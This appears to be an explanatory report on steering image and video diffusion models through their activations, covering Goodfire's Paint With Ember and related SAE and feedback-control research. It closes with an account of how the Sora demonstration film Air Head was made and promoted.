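A single picture can have hundreds of active features, which is too many for a palette. Goodfire therefore groups them by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates one large table as the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ F · B

- A has 256 rows, one for each patch, and 10,240 columns, one for each feature.
- F has 256 rows and N columns, and records how strongly each of N factors is present in each patch.
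- B has N rows and 10,240 columns, and records which features make up each factor.

The tables contain no negative numbers, so factors can only add to one another. They tend to correspond to separate parts of a scene. Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually worked best. With three factors, one example picture split into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. A language model that can read images names the factors.

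The features are the same for every picture, but the tool computes new factors for each picture. The app calls these factors "concepts", and users paint with them.

### One brush stroke

Suppose a picture has a "dog" factor, and the user paints with it over an area four patches wide and three high. The tool sets the dog column of F to the chosen strength in the 12 rows for those patches. Dragging the dog moves these values to other rows, and erasing it sets them to zero.

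The tool then multiplies F by B to get the feature values for each patch. If the dog factor contains 3 units of a fur feature and 1 unit of a snout feature, painting at a strength of 2 gives 6 units of fur and 2 of snout. The decoder turns these values into an activation. With two-number vectors instead of 1,280, fur might be (0.6, 0.8) and snout (1, 0). The dog's contribution to each painted patch is then

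6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5.6, 4.8)

The tool injects the result at down.2.1, and the rest of the network runs as usual. Goodfire does not give the injection formula, so it is unclear whether the painted activations replace the originals or are added to them. A stroke indicates where a dog should be, to the nearest 32 pixels. The later blocks then fill in detail, colour and texture, and the image decoder produces the pixels.

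Users can also change what a factor contains by editing its row in B. In Goodfire's example, this made a boat less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails.

### Testing cause and effect

Goodfire's announcement shows that painting can work but doesn't measure how often it does. The most relevant measurements are in the paper Paint With Ember built on, *One-Step is Enough* by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They ran SDXL-Turbo on 1.5 million captions and recorded what four of its blocks added to each patch, which gave 384 million vectors per block. They trained SAEs for each block, and the best had 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time.

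To switch a feature on, they add it to the block's output in a chosen area:

Δ′ = Δ + αMf

Δ is the block's normal contribution at a patch, f is the feature and α is the strength. M is 1 inside the area and 0 outside it.

The SAEs were trained on one-step generation, but their features also worked in the four-step version and in the original SDXL, which takes 20 or more steps. SDXL needed one adjustment because it uses classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt. A feature that shifts both predictions equally is therefore not amplified. In one test, a tiger-texture feature added to both had no visible effect, even at double strength. Surkov and colleagues got the best results by adding the feature to the prediction with the prompt and subtracting it from the prediction without the prompt.

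The researchers' main test, RIEBench, transfers features between two pictures. The model generates both from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny". Another network outlines each animal. They then find the features that account for a larger share of the activity in the pig than in the bunny, and generate the bunny again, adding the strongest pig features and subtracting the strongest bunny ones. A good result has a high CLIP score for the pig prompt and a low LPIPS distance from the original bunny picture.

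The test covers nine kinds of edit. Surkov and colleagues took 50 examples of each and kept 296 of the 450 after checking that the relevant details were present and correctly outlined. The results therefore apply only to cases where the model had already followed both prompts.

The researchers compared SAE features with individual neurons and with plain steering, which transfers the whole average activation. An earlier version of the paper reported that SAE features worked better for every edit except deleting objects. The final version reports no significant difference between the three methods for most kinds of edit. But SAE edits need far fewer parts. In the bunny example, the researchers transferred 40 to 640 features, compared with 12,800 to 204,800 neurons. This matters for a paint tool because a person can browse and combine a few dozen features but not thousands of neurons.

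It makes sense that plain steering did well, because an SAE approximates an activation as a sum of features. Transferring enough of those features transfers the activation itself, except for the SAE's errors.

When the researchers tried to delete an object, it often moved to another part of the picture. On FLUX.1-schnell, none of the methods could reliably delete objects or change poses. Steering FLUX at block 18 alone required high strengths, while adding the same vector at every block from 18 onwards worked better at low strengths. The researchers' best guess is that spreading the change out causes fewer artefacts. That fits the possibility that some of the sudden jumps Butt and colleagues saw came from steering at block 18 alone.

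### Which blocks control composition and style

Surkov and colleagues also removed each block's contribution in turn and measured how much the picture changed, averaged over 20 prompts. In a separate test, they strengthened and weakened features where they were already active, and compared how much the colour changed inside and outside those areas. The last two columns below show these colour changes, on a scale from 0 to 765, for the strongest weakening they tested.

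| Block | Apparent role | Change when removed (LPIPS) | Change inside the area | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.512 | 148.2 | 116.0 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, possibly abstract relations | 0.345 | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 0.395 | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.521 | 125.0 | 26.8 |

(The paper's caption gives the inside and outside figures in the opposite order, but its text and the pattern of results support the order here.)

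Removing any of the other seven blocks that read the prompt changed the picture less, with scores from 0.161 to 0.281. Some of the network's other components had even larger effects, up to 0.851, but the researchers did not train SAEs on those.

There is good evidence that up.0.1 is the style block. In RIEBench, edits to colour, material, background or style used its features most heavily. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt and switched on one of these features everywhere, the resulting images looked like textures. Wang and colleagues had also found separate style and layout blocks in SDXL when they fed in reference images.

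The role of down.2.1 is less certain. Removing it changes the size, orientation and framing of objects, and its features can produce recognisable things from an empty prompt. But these features were rarely selected on RIEBench, even for changing or adding objects, which surprised the researchers. The two images in each RIEBench pair come from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so they may already share a composition, leaving little for this block to change.

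The table also shows that weakening a feature at down.2.1 changed the picture almost as much outside the area where the feature was active as inside it. At up.0.1, the change was nearly five times as large inside as outside. Someone who paints a dog at down.2.1 may therefore change the rest of the garden too. Goodfire's canvas can specify the whole scene at once, which might limit the problem, but the company has not published a measurement of this.

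Composition forms early in other models as well. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the coarse layout emerges before the first denoising update.

### What Goodfire says about the tool's limits

The public version of Paint With Ember uses the text prompt only for style. Goodfire tried open-ended prompts in earlier versions, but the prompt and the painted activations could interact in unintuitive ways, especially when they conflicted. If a user paints a dog and prompts for a cat, the two compete at every later block that takes the prompt as input. In user testing, people enjoyed the tool more with the restriction.

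The canvas controls what appears in the picture and where, but the picture's style still comes from the text prompt. Goodfire expects that SAEs trained on later layers could control style without a prompt, and the results for up.0.1 make that plausible.

Goodfire also warns that some of its feature labels are misleading. To label a feature, it steered SDXL-Turbo towards that feature with an empty prompt, generated three images from different seeds and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe them. This works for features that represent an object, such as a hat, but some features only mark a position, such as the four corners of the image or its top edge. Steering towards one of these still produces a picture of something, and the label may describe that instead. Goodfire excludes these features when computing factors, because otherwise some of the resulting concepts would be stripes along the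 border.

Surkov and colleagues give a rough idea of how reliable such labels can be, although they used their own SAE and had GPT-4o write the labels from images that activated each feature. For each feature in down.2.1, they generated images from 100 prompts that closely matched its label. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the images, compared with 6% for a random baseline, so the labels were informative but often failed to predict when a feature would be active.

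Even a correctly labelled feature may capture less than its label suggests. Goodfire's SAE has features for cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around them, but no single feature for a whole cat's head. A factor that combined many features produced a convincing head, while its strongest feature alone produced an odd creature. *Inside BSF*, an article about Goodfire's later research, describes a similar problem with continuous properties. An SAE may assign one feature to a curve at 10 degrees and another to the same curve at 20 degrees, with nothing to link them. Butt and colleagues found that hair types lie along a curve rather than a straight line, which is consistent with this problem.

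Goodfire deserves credit for including this kind of information, which companies often leave out of launch announcements. It also released the SAE so that others could check the features, and it let people try the tool, which was a better test than hand-picked pictures.

SDXL-Turbo also suited the demonstration because it has open weights, 3.5 billion parameters and a block that largely handles composition, and it is fast enough for interactive painting. A larger transformer has no such obvious place to paint, but SAEs do work on larger models. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that SAE features in FLUX.1 were easier to interpret than neurons and could steer its images.

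### Recognising a concept is easier than controlling it

Later studies have tested SAE steering more strictly. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to erase objects using four SAE systems, including Surkov and colleagues'. The features were good at finding a horse in a picture, but subtracting them to remove it was much less successful, because weak steering left the horse in place and strong steering damaged the image. They found that steering pushed activations outside the range the model normally produces.

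Results were cleaner when the SAE was used only to locate the horse, and the patches it covered were then replaced with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. On a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles, this raised the average score to as much as 95.33%, an improvement of 3.82% over the best earlier SAE method for erasing objects.

These results are weaker evidence against painting than against erasing. The failed methods apply large negative strengths, while Goodfire's eraser sets a factor to zero and painting adds features in positive amounts. But painting at a very high strength could presumably also push the activations too far.

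In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single feature is enough to make a specific change, such as turning a dress red. They collected the image patches that most strongly activated each feature and used an image-and-text encoder to find the feature whose patches best matched the request. They then added that feature inside an outline of the dress. Across 1,000 cases, they compared the result with an ideal method that first generates the desired picture and uses its activations. A single feature achieved up to 86% of the ideal method's gain in matching the request.

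That figure is a best case because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case and counted the best one. A user would have to find that strength by trial and error, and a poor choice can make the result worse. In one red-dress example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 made the dress no redder by their measure but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

### Is it still available, and do commercial products use it?

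It is unclear whether Paint With Ember still runs. In a February 2026 notice added to an older post, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire said it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. That post is about a separate tool for steering a language model, and the painting announcement has no such notice. Goodfire's current product, described in *Build AI models the way you write software*, is a platform for developers to understand and debug their own models. It is available on request and is not an image tool.

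Surkov and colleagues list their own painting demonstrations for SDXL-Turbo, SDXL and FLUX on their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*. These let users paint with individual features, so they are closer to a research tool than Goodfire's palette of factors is. According to the page, Goodfire used the group's technique for making preview pictures of features.

A brief search in late 2026 found no commercial image or video product that offers activation steering, or whose maker acknowledges using it. The closest was a project at Adobe. Adobe Research (2025) describes a system that explores the variations a model can produce, such as dogs that look more like golden retrievers or more like pit bulls, and makes a slider for each. The researchers hope custom sliders could one day appear when a user types a prompt, but they do not describe them as a feature of any Adobe product.

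The sliders may not involve activation steering either. The project grew out of earlier "concept sliders", which use LoRA add-ons to change the model's weights. The two methods could look the same to a customer. A company could add a steering vector on its own servers and label the control "more watercolour", so the lack of public examples doesn't prove that no company does this.

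## Steering vectors in video models

Researchers have also steered the activations of open video models to suppress unsafe content, add a colour, improve general quality and make a rolling ball change direction. Choosing the vector and the right strength is harder for video than for images.

### Why video is harder

A video model has many more activations. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, give the figures for Wan 2.1-14B, an open video model. Its autoencoder compresses a clip of 41 frames at 480p to 11 latent frames, because it stores the first frame alone and the rest in groups of four. Each latent frame has 30 × 52 patches, with 5,120 numbers per patch, so one layer holds

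11 × 30 × 52 × 5,120 = 87,859,200 activation values

That is about seven times as many as one block of FLUX.1 holds for a 1,024 × 1,024 image.

Adding a steering vector at one block also affects every later block and denoising step. Wan 2.1-14B has 40 blocks, so a fast four-step version makes 160 block passes and a 50-step run makes 2,000. Adding the same vector at every pass can compound its effect and distort the video, but weakening the vector to avoid this may keep the concept from appearing at all.

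Finally, some properties belong to one part of a video. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied simulated clips of moving balls in three open video models. They could read a ball's speed and direction most accurately from the 1–2% of tokens around the ball. To make a left-rolling ball roll right, they used a separate vector for each token, early in generation. This worked more often than a prompt saying that the ball rolls right. The prompt reversed 30% of the clips on Wan 2.1, 4% on Open-Sora 2.0 and 1.7% on CogVideoX-1.5. Adding the same vector to every token did not work in their experiments, and they could not reliably steer other physical properties.

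The simplest approach is still to use a fixed direction. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) computes one for each denoising step from 500 prompts and a safety classifier's ratings, then adds it at a single block during the first half of generation. Every clip gets the same adjustment, even if it is already moving away from unsafe content.

### Steering with feedback

Hong and colleagues adjust the steering as the model generates the video. Their five-stage method, LA-LQR, is named after the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering.

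**1. Find the relevant directions.** The researchers write 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, much as Konovalova and colleagues did for images. For red, one prompt describes "a single red vase" in a studio video and the other omits "red". The researchers subtract one prompt's activations from the other's in each pair, then find the 64 main directions along which the differences vary. They can then summarise 87.9 million activation values as 64 numbers, written z.

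**2. Estimate how those numbers change.** For small changes, the method assumes that each stage of generation acts roughly like a matrix multiplication:

δz(next) ≈ A · δz + B · u

Here δz is a small change in the 64 numbers, and u is the correction that the method adds. A describes how the model carries the change forward, and B describes the effect of the correction. A has 64 × 64 entries. Without the compression, it would have 87.9 million rows and as many columns, and take up more than 30 petabytes.

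Hong and colleagues compute these matrices on one prompt and reuse them for others. To justify this, they computed A for 20 prompts and found that the matrices were much more similar to one another than random matrices are. That test is fairly easy to pass, and they acknowledge that the approximation may fail on prompts chosen to break it.

**3. Setting a target.** The average difference between the paired prompts gives a direction v within the 64 numbers. The concept's current strength is v · z, and the target is a chosen multiple of the average difference.

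**4. Weigh the error against the size of the push.** The regulator looks for corrections that minimise a total cost over the rest of the run. In simplified form, each stage adds

Q × (target − strength)² + R × (size of correction)²

Suppose there is only one stage, the strength is 3 below the target, and each unit of correction raises the strength by 1. The best correction is then 3Q / (Q + R). With Q = R = 1, it is 1.5, which closes half the gap, and raising Q to 3 increases it to 2.25, which closes three quarters. The method therefore balances reaching the target against disturbing the model, and a higher Q makes the steering stronger.

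**5. Correction during generation.** The method solves this problem in advance and stores the results. During generation, it measures the concept's strength at each block and adds a correction proportional to the gap between that strength and the target. The correction drops to zero if the strength reaches the target on its own, and changes sign if it overshoots. The feedback controller that Nguyen and colleagues applied to FLUX.1 computes its vectors beforehand, so it can't respond to an individual image in this way.

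In the main experiments, Hong and colleagues measure the concept in the video activations but add the correction to the text vectors that reach the video tokens through cross-attention. Steering the video tokens directly also produced red, but it was more likely to overshoot and leave visual artefacts.

### What LA-LQR achieved

The test closest to style control used the colour red. Hong and colleagues started with a prompt for a figure in a neon-lit alley with pink and blue reflections, then raised Q in five steps. Red became steadily more prominent in the frames they show. They give no scores for this test and show only one prompt with one seed. A colour is also much simpler than a medium or a kind of brushwork, so it is unclear whether the method could give a clip a watercolour look.

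The measured results are about safety. Hong and colleagues ran harmful prompts through four-step versions of Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 and had GPT-4o judge whether each video contained the unwanted content. They also had GPT-4o describe the steered and unsteered videos, and used a text encoder to measure how similar the descriptions were.

| Method | Violations, Wan | Similarity to unsteered video, Wan | Violations, Hunyuan | Similarity to unsteered video, Hunyuan |
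|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.9% | – | 31.5% | – |
| Editing the weights | 36.3% | 0.828 | 32.6% | 0.739 |
| Steering selected text tokens | 31.9% | 0.785 | 32.6% | 0.725 |
| SAFREE (filters the text vectors) | 26.1% | 0.671 | 28.6% | 0.711 |
| LA-LQR | 14.6% | 0.613 | 12.2% | 0.645 |

LA-LQR removed far more unwanted content than the other methods, but the abstract's claim that it preserves "prompt fidelity" is harder to support. Its average similarity score is the lowest on both models. Hong and colleagues argue that removing harmful content requires a larger change of meaning. The table partly supports this, since similarity tends to fall as violations do, and editing the weights scored highest on Wan while removing almost nothing. But the score can't distinguish a scene that lost only its harmful content from one that lost everything else too. A test on harmless prompts,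 where the ideal method would change nothing, would help settle this, but Hong and colleagues don't report one.

The main measure of video quality was subject consistency, or how much the subject looks the same throughout a clip. The average rose from 0.964 to 0.971 on Wan and from 0.949 to 0.967 on Hunyuan. However, a clip with little movement can score well on this measure. In Hunyuan's animal-abuse category, subject consistency rose from 0.951 to 0.975, while the share of clips with large movements fell from 96% to 59%. In other categories that share stayed about the same or rose, so LA-LQR doesn't always suppress motion.

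The evidence is weakest for dangers that develop over a sequence of actions, the category most specific to video. Violations in this category fell from 10.9% to 7.3% on Wan. The reported margins of error suggest a sample of about 55 videos, so violations probably fell from six to four.

The method also needs a lot of storage. A set of 64 directions for Wan contains about 5.6 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at two bytes each, and different groups of layers need different sets.

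### Massive activations

In March 2026, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues introduced a much simpler intervention that improves quality without adding a concept, in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*. They examined four open video models and found that in each one, a single position in the activation vector held values more than 50 times the typical peak. In the small version of Wan 2.1, this is position 1,188 of 1,536. These massive activations are largest in the first latent frame and along the edges of later frames.

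The pattern seems to come from the autoencoder, which pads the start and edges of a video with empty values, so those parts of the latent contain less information. In Wan, the first latent frame contains about a quarter as much content as a later one.

A massive activation reduces the influence of the other numbers in its token. Before each main operation, the network rescales the token to a standard size, so one huge number leaves less room for the rest. For one common kind of rescaling, the rest shrink by a factor of

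1 / √(1 + A² / E)

where A is the massive activation and E is the sum of the squares of the other numbers. If E is 100 and A is 10, the factor is 0.71. If A rises to 25, it is 0.37. Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency in Wan. Enlarging the massive activations roughly halved the updates that the next block made to those tokens, and setting them to zero increased the updates by 30–50%.

The STAS method makes these activations larger at the first frame and along the top and bottom edges, at one layer and only in the early steps. It sets them to a multiple of the largest value anywhere in the video, 2.5 times for the small Wan model. This is meant to stop low-information parts of the latent from disturbing the rest while the overall structure forms.

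The gains are consistent but small. On VBench, a video benchmark scored out of 100, the small Wan model's score rose from 81.39 to 81.76, and the other three models gained between 0.11 and 0.27 points. Nine people compared videos from three of the models and preferred the STAS versions 55–58% of the time. If each person judged all 20 pairs for a model, 55% would be 99 votes to 81, which could easily be chance. STAS added only 0.06 seconds to a running time of 234.47 seconds.

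Large movements became slightly less common on all four models. Cheng and colleagues argue that the benchmark counts some glitches as motion, and show a tennis racket that disappears and returns in the original clip but remains visible in the steered one. They also acknowledge that STAS may weaken subtle motion. A customer comparing two clips might notice either effect, but could not use STAS to choose a style or a subject.

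### Reproducing reinforcement learning with constant vectors

Developers often improve a trained generator with reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates outputs, a scoring program rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that adding a small set of constant vectors to the original model reproduces most of the improvement.

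The method adds one vector to every token at the output of each block. The vectors may differ between blocks, between early and late steps, and between the predictions with and without the prompt, but they are the same for every prompt and seed. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), the vectors contain 288,768 numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the RL-trained LoRA.

To fit the vectors, Meral and colleagues take finished outputs from the RL-tuned model and mix noise back in. They give the same noisy input to the tuned model and to the original model with the vectors added, and compare the predicted velocities:

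loss = average of ‖v(original + vectors) − v(tuned)‖²

If one number in the velocity is 0.5 in the original model and 0.8 in the tuned model, it adds (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 to the loss. Training changes only the vectors and does not use the scoring program.

The researchers compared this with the usual approach from the image methods, which averages the difference in activations between the two models. The table shows how much of the RL-tuned model's gain each approach recovered. PickScore and the HPS scores predict human preferences, the text score measures whether the model renders requested words, and GenEval measures whether it combines objects correctly.

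| Original model | Score | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, another RL version | PickScore | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Puzzle rules | 60.8% | 89.8% |

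Averaged vectors do worse than fitted ones for different reasons on PickScore and text rendering. For PickScore on SD3.5-M, the averaged vectors point in nearly the right direction but are too short. Lengthening them to match the fitted ones raised the gain from 0.952 to 1.231 points, compared with 1.416 for the fitted vectors. For text rendering, the averaged vectors point in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the averaged direction, the rest still kept 96% of the gain. A likely explanation is that the largest changes in the activations dominate an average but may have little effect on the picture, whereas fitting optimizes a vector for its effect on the model's output.

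Vectors trained from scratch with RL on SD3.5-M slightly exceeded the gains of the RL-tuned models, reaching 103.6% of the gain on PickScore and 104.6% on text rendering. In a study, 25 raters preferred the steered models' images to the original models' 60–65% of the time and had no clear preference between steering and ordinary RL.

### How one constant can help different prompts

The same vectors can help a model write "Tacos Save Lives" on one sign and "Spin Masters" on another because they change how the model uses the prompt, which supplies the words.

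SD3.5-M uses joint attention, so an image patch divides its attention between the text and the rest of the image. Let m be the share that goes to the text. If a steering vector shifts every text key by the same amount δ, the new share m′ follows from

m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) × e^(q · δ / √d)

where q is the patch's query and d is its length. Suppose two patches each give 20% of their attention to the text. If q · δ / √d is 1 for the first patch, its share rises to about 40%. If it is −1 for the second, its share falls to about 8%. The patches respond differently to the same shift because their queries differ, and the first now takes in more of whatever the prompt says. In the real model, other layers add further differences.

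Meral and colleagues tested this route by replacing the text keys and values that the image patches attend to with those from the unsteered model. Only 20.5% of the text-rendering gain and 10.5% of the PickScore gain remained. The same change removed most of the gain from the RL-tuned models, so steering and RL tuning both improve the picture largely through the text keys and values.

Wan 2.1 must work somewhat differently from SD3.5-M. Its video tokens attend to the text through cross-attention, which includes only the text keys. Shifting all these keys equally changes all of a video token's attention scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels the change. Consistent with this, adding a constant only to the key input recovered almost none of the HPSv3 gain, while adding one to the whole text input recovered 95%. The frozen layers must still turn a constant into prompt-specific changes,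 but the researchers traced how this happens only in SD3.5-M.

Constant vectors are less effective at teaching a model something new. Meral and colleagues trained LoRAs of FLUX.1-dev to draw six fictional people, then tried to reproduce each LoRA with constant vectors. The vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, while a small LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81–91%. The vectors captured the general appearance but often missed the details of identity. So a constant vector might bring out a watercolour style the model has already learned, but an illustrator's unfamiliar style would probably need a LoRA or a style reference.

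### How far the video result goes

The vectors recovered 111.9% of RL's gain on Wan2.1-1.3B as measured by HPSv3, which rates individual frames and so captures little about motion. They recovered less of the gain on separate scores for motion quality (87.5%) and agreement with the prompt (79.4%), both with wide margins of error. Fitting ignores the scores, so an imperfect copy of the tuned model can end up above it on one score and below it on another. Encouragingly, the researchers tested the vectors on clips of 81 frames after fitting them on clips of only 33.

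The other video model, a version of Wan2.2-5B, solves visual puzzles, for example by circling the shape that continues a sequence. The vectors recovered 89.8% of its gain, with a 95% interval from 76.2% to 105.6%.

Meral and colleagues evaluated six public RL-tuned video models, and only these two showed a reliable gain to reproduce. One of the others scored well below its original model, and three had gains too small to distinguish from zero. Some of these tests used only 64 or 100 prompts, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the video evidence comes from two models, and the researchers say their claim does not extend to RL for video in general.

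Two differences may explain why one constant for all tokens worked for Meral and colleagues when a single vector failed for Kneifl and colleagues. A general improvement in quality can apply across the whole frame, while reversing a ball's motion requires a change at a location that moves over time. Meral and colleagues also fitted their directions to change the model's output, whereas Kneifl and colleagues used directions that were good for reading information from the model. Art style is probably closer to general quality, because a watercolour look should affect every patch of every frame.

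### Who can add or detect the vectors

Fitting the vectors for each video model took up to 70 hours on one high-end H100 graphics processor. Applying them then takes one addition per block output, and each model's set has 184,320 numbers, which would fit in a file of less than a megabyte. These computing and storage needs would therefore hardly stop a company from using the vectors in a product.

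As with images, though, adding a vector requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model cannot do it unless the company provides a control.

Customers also cannot detect a steering vector directly. A company could host a published model with its weights unchanged and use a vector to make its videos noticeably different. If the product let customers fix the seed, they might see that the output had changed, but new weights or a rewritten prompt could also explain it. Side effects may not distinguish a vector from new weights either. On SD3.5-M, one RL-tuned model reduced a measure of colour variation to 55% of its original value, and the matching vectors reduced it to 54%. Both also cut the variety among images for the same prompt by about half.

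## Air Head and how a Sora demonstration film was made

From February to December 2024, before OpenAI released its video generator Sora, most people knew it only through clips that OpenAI had published. One of the best known was *Air Head*, a roughly 80-second film about Sonny, a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Its makers explained in several interviews how they produced it. They used an early prototype, and OpenAI has since closed the product that grew out of it, so their figures are not a guide to current video models.

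### What the filmmakers could control

A Toronto production company and band called shy kids made the film with a team of three. Walter Woodman wrote and directed it, Sidney Leeder produced it and Patrick Cederberg handled post-production. The most detailed account is fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), a mid-April interview with Cederberg.

The team could prompt Sora only with text, which ChatGPT expanded first. The longer prompt appeared along a timeline, where the team could edit what should happen at each point in the clip. Cederberg found this imprecise and compared it to a slot machine. The team could also choose the clip's length, resolution and shape, but could not supply a picture. In its technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI had already shown Sora animating still images and extending clips, so the testers had fewer controls than the company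 had demonstrated.

Nothing carried over from one clip to the next, and even the same prompt gave a different result the second time. The team therefore described Sonny's clothes and type of balloon in great detail in every prompt. The choice of character also helped. In No Film School's *How Good is Sora Actually?*, Woodman compares Sonny to the dog in the *Air Bud* films, because viewers can't tell one golden retriever from another. A character with a human face would presumably have been much harder to keep consistent.

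Camera movements were also unreliable. Cederberg said the angles were "kind of random" at first, and later had the impression, without an actual count, that a request for a pan would work "six out of 10 times". A clip with the right movement could still show the wrong balloon.

The team could control style only through text prompts. Adding "35mm film" to the prompts gave a fairly consistent look, and "high contrast" or "key lighting" usually produced something close to the lighting they wanted. They still adjusted the colours of the whole film and added grain and flicker to make the clips match, so the film's uniform look is weak evidence of how well Sora could keep a style consistent. Sora also rejected prompts for an "Aronofsky type shot", after the director Darren Aronofsky, and a "Hitchcock zoom", although that is a common name for a camera technique.

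### Three hundred to one

Each clip took about 10 to 20 minutes to generate. A 20-second clip took little longer than a 3-second one, so the team usually asked for 20 seconds to improve their chances of getting usable footage. Sometimes they kept only two or three seconds.

Cederberg told fxguide that the team had made "hundreds of generations at 10 to 20 seconds a piece". He guessed that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used, but warned that his maths was bad, and the two estimates are inconsistent. For an 80-second film, a ratio of 300 to 1 means 24,000 seconds of footage, or 1,200 clips even at 20 seconds each. Generating that many clips one at a time, at 15 minutes each, would have taken 300 hours. If the team made 600 clips averaging 15 seconds, the ratio would be about 110 to 1. The real ratio may therefore have been closer to 100 to 1, in which case viewers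 saw about one per cent of the footage Sora produced.

Another early user, the director Paul Trillo, similarly generated hundreds of clips for a TED promotional video and used about a dozen, according to Tom's Guide's *Remember the ballon head Sora video*.

The three members of shy kids finished *Air Head* in one and a half to two weeks, according to fxguide, although Leeder had earlier said it took a little over a week. Woodman pointed out that they were experienced at this kind of work and that beginners might need much longer.

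To save time, the team generated everything at 480p, although Sora could produce 720p, and enlarged the clips with separate software from Topaz. If the finished film is in 1080p, each frame has about five times as many pixels as in the original clips, so some of the fine detail comes from Topaz. Enlarging the clips outside Sora also avoided unwanted changes. Don Allen Stevenson III, another early tester, found that asking Sora for a higher-resolution version meant generating the clip again, which could change the camera angle or move objects.

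### What the team did by hand

The balloon needed the most work. It often came out in the wrong colour, and sometimes had a face that looked drawn on with a marker. Sora also tended to add a string, which hung down the front of Sonny's shirt. The team removed the faces and strings and recoloured the balloons.

Recolouring a balloon without changing the sky behind it requires an outline of the balloon in every frame. Drawing these outlines is called rotoscoping. Computer-animation software can export them automatically, but Sora could not. At 24 frames a second, a three-second shot has 72 frames to outline, although effects software can do part of the tracking.

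In one prominent scene, Sonny chases his balloon head across a park. Sora generated a man with a head chasing a red balloon, so the team painted out his head and made the balloon yellow.

The team also wanted a shot that rose from Sonny's jeans to his balloon, but Sora always kept the balloon in view. To create the movement themselves, they generated a portrait clip that showed all of Sonny, placed a landscape crop over his jeans, and moved the crop upwards. If the clip was 9:16 and the crop was 16:9, the crop used less than a third of each frame.

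Many clips also appeared to run at 50–75% of normal speed, although nobody had asked for slow motion. The team sped them up, which would cut a 20-second clip at half speed to 10 seconds.

Still, all the footage came from Sora, and some shots needed little repair. The balloon drifting over a motor race appears much as Sora generated it. Woodman said the faces of passengers in a train carriage were "all Sora". Cederberg voices Sonny, and the music is an existing shy kids song.

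### What OpenAI told viewers

OpenAI presented *Air Head* on 25 March 2024 in *Sora: first impressions*, alongside work by six other artists. OpenAI now states on that page that the artists edited the videos and "had the freedom to modify the content Sora generated", and links to an account of how shy kids made the film.

Futurism, however, wrote that OpenAI had presented the film "without any disclaimer" about extra editing, and heise online's *Sora's "Air Head"* reported that the company had given no information about post-production. Those reports could be accurate if OpenAI added its sentence about editing later. The sentence was there by 27 April 2024, but criticism of the film was already spreading on social media by then. OpenAI seems to have changed the page at some point, because No Film School's *First Impressions of OpenAI's Sora Are Looking Scarily Good* quotes a phrase about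 "valuable feedback from the creative community" that is no longer there. It is unclear whether viewers saw the sentence about editing on the first day.

The filmmakers were open about the work. Three days after the film appeared, MIT Technology Review reported in *How three filmmakers created Sora’s latest stunning videos* (2024) that they had used visual effects to fix the balloon in some shots. By 3 April, Cederberg had told No Film School that "a big chunk of it was in VFX", and Y.M.Cinema's *Sora* (2024) had directed readers to a behind-the-scenes video. The fxguide interview added figures and examples to what was already public.

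The early coverage was confusing. The MIT Technology Review article described everything in *Air Head* as "raw output from Sora" just before it described the film's post-processing. It also quoted Trillo saying that his own film in the same showcase had "No color correction or post FX". After a fair amount of experimenting, Trillo had used prompts alone to get a look like vintage 16mm film. His film is much better evidence of what Sora could do with style, but OpenAI's general sentence about editing covers both films, so viewers can't tell from it which one was post-processed.

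Later that year, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just dropped 2 new Sora videos* described two more showcase films as made "entirely using video generated by the Sora model". That description would also fit *Air Head*, so it doesn't rule out extensive repairs to the footage.

### A misleading demonstration or a normal film?

Critics objected mainly to how OpenAI promoted the film. TechRadar's *Turns out the viral 'Air Head' Sora video wasn't purely the work* argued that OpenAI's posts on YouTube and elsewhere gave the impression that AI alone had produced the visuals, and called the lack of transparency "worrying".

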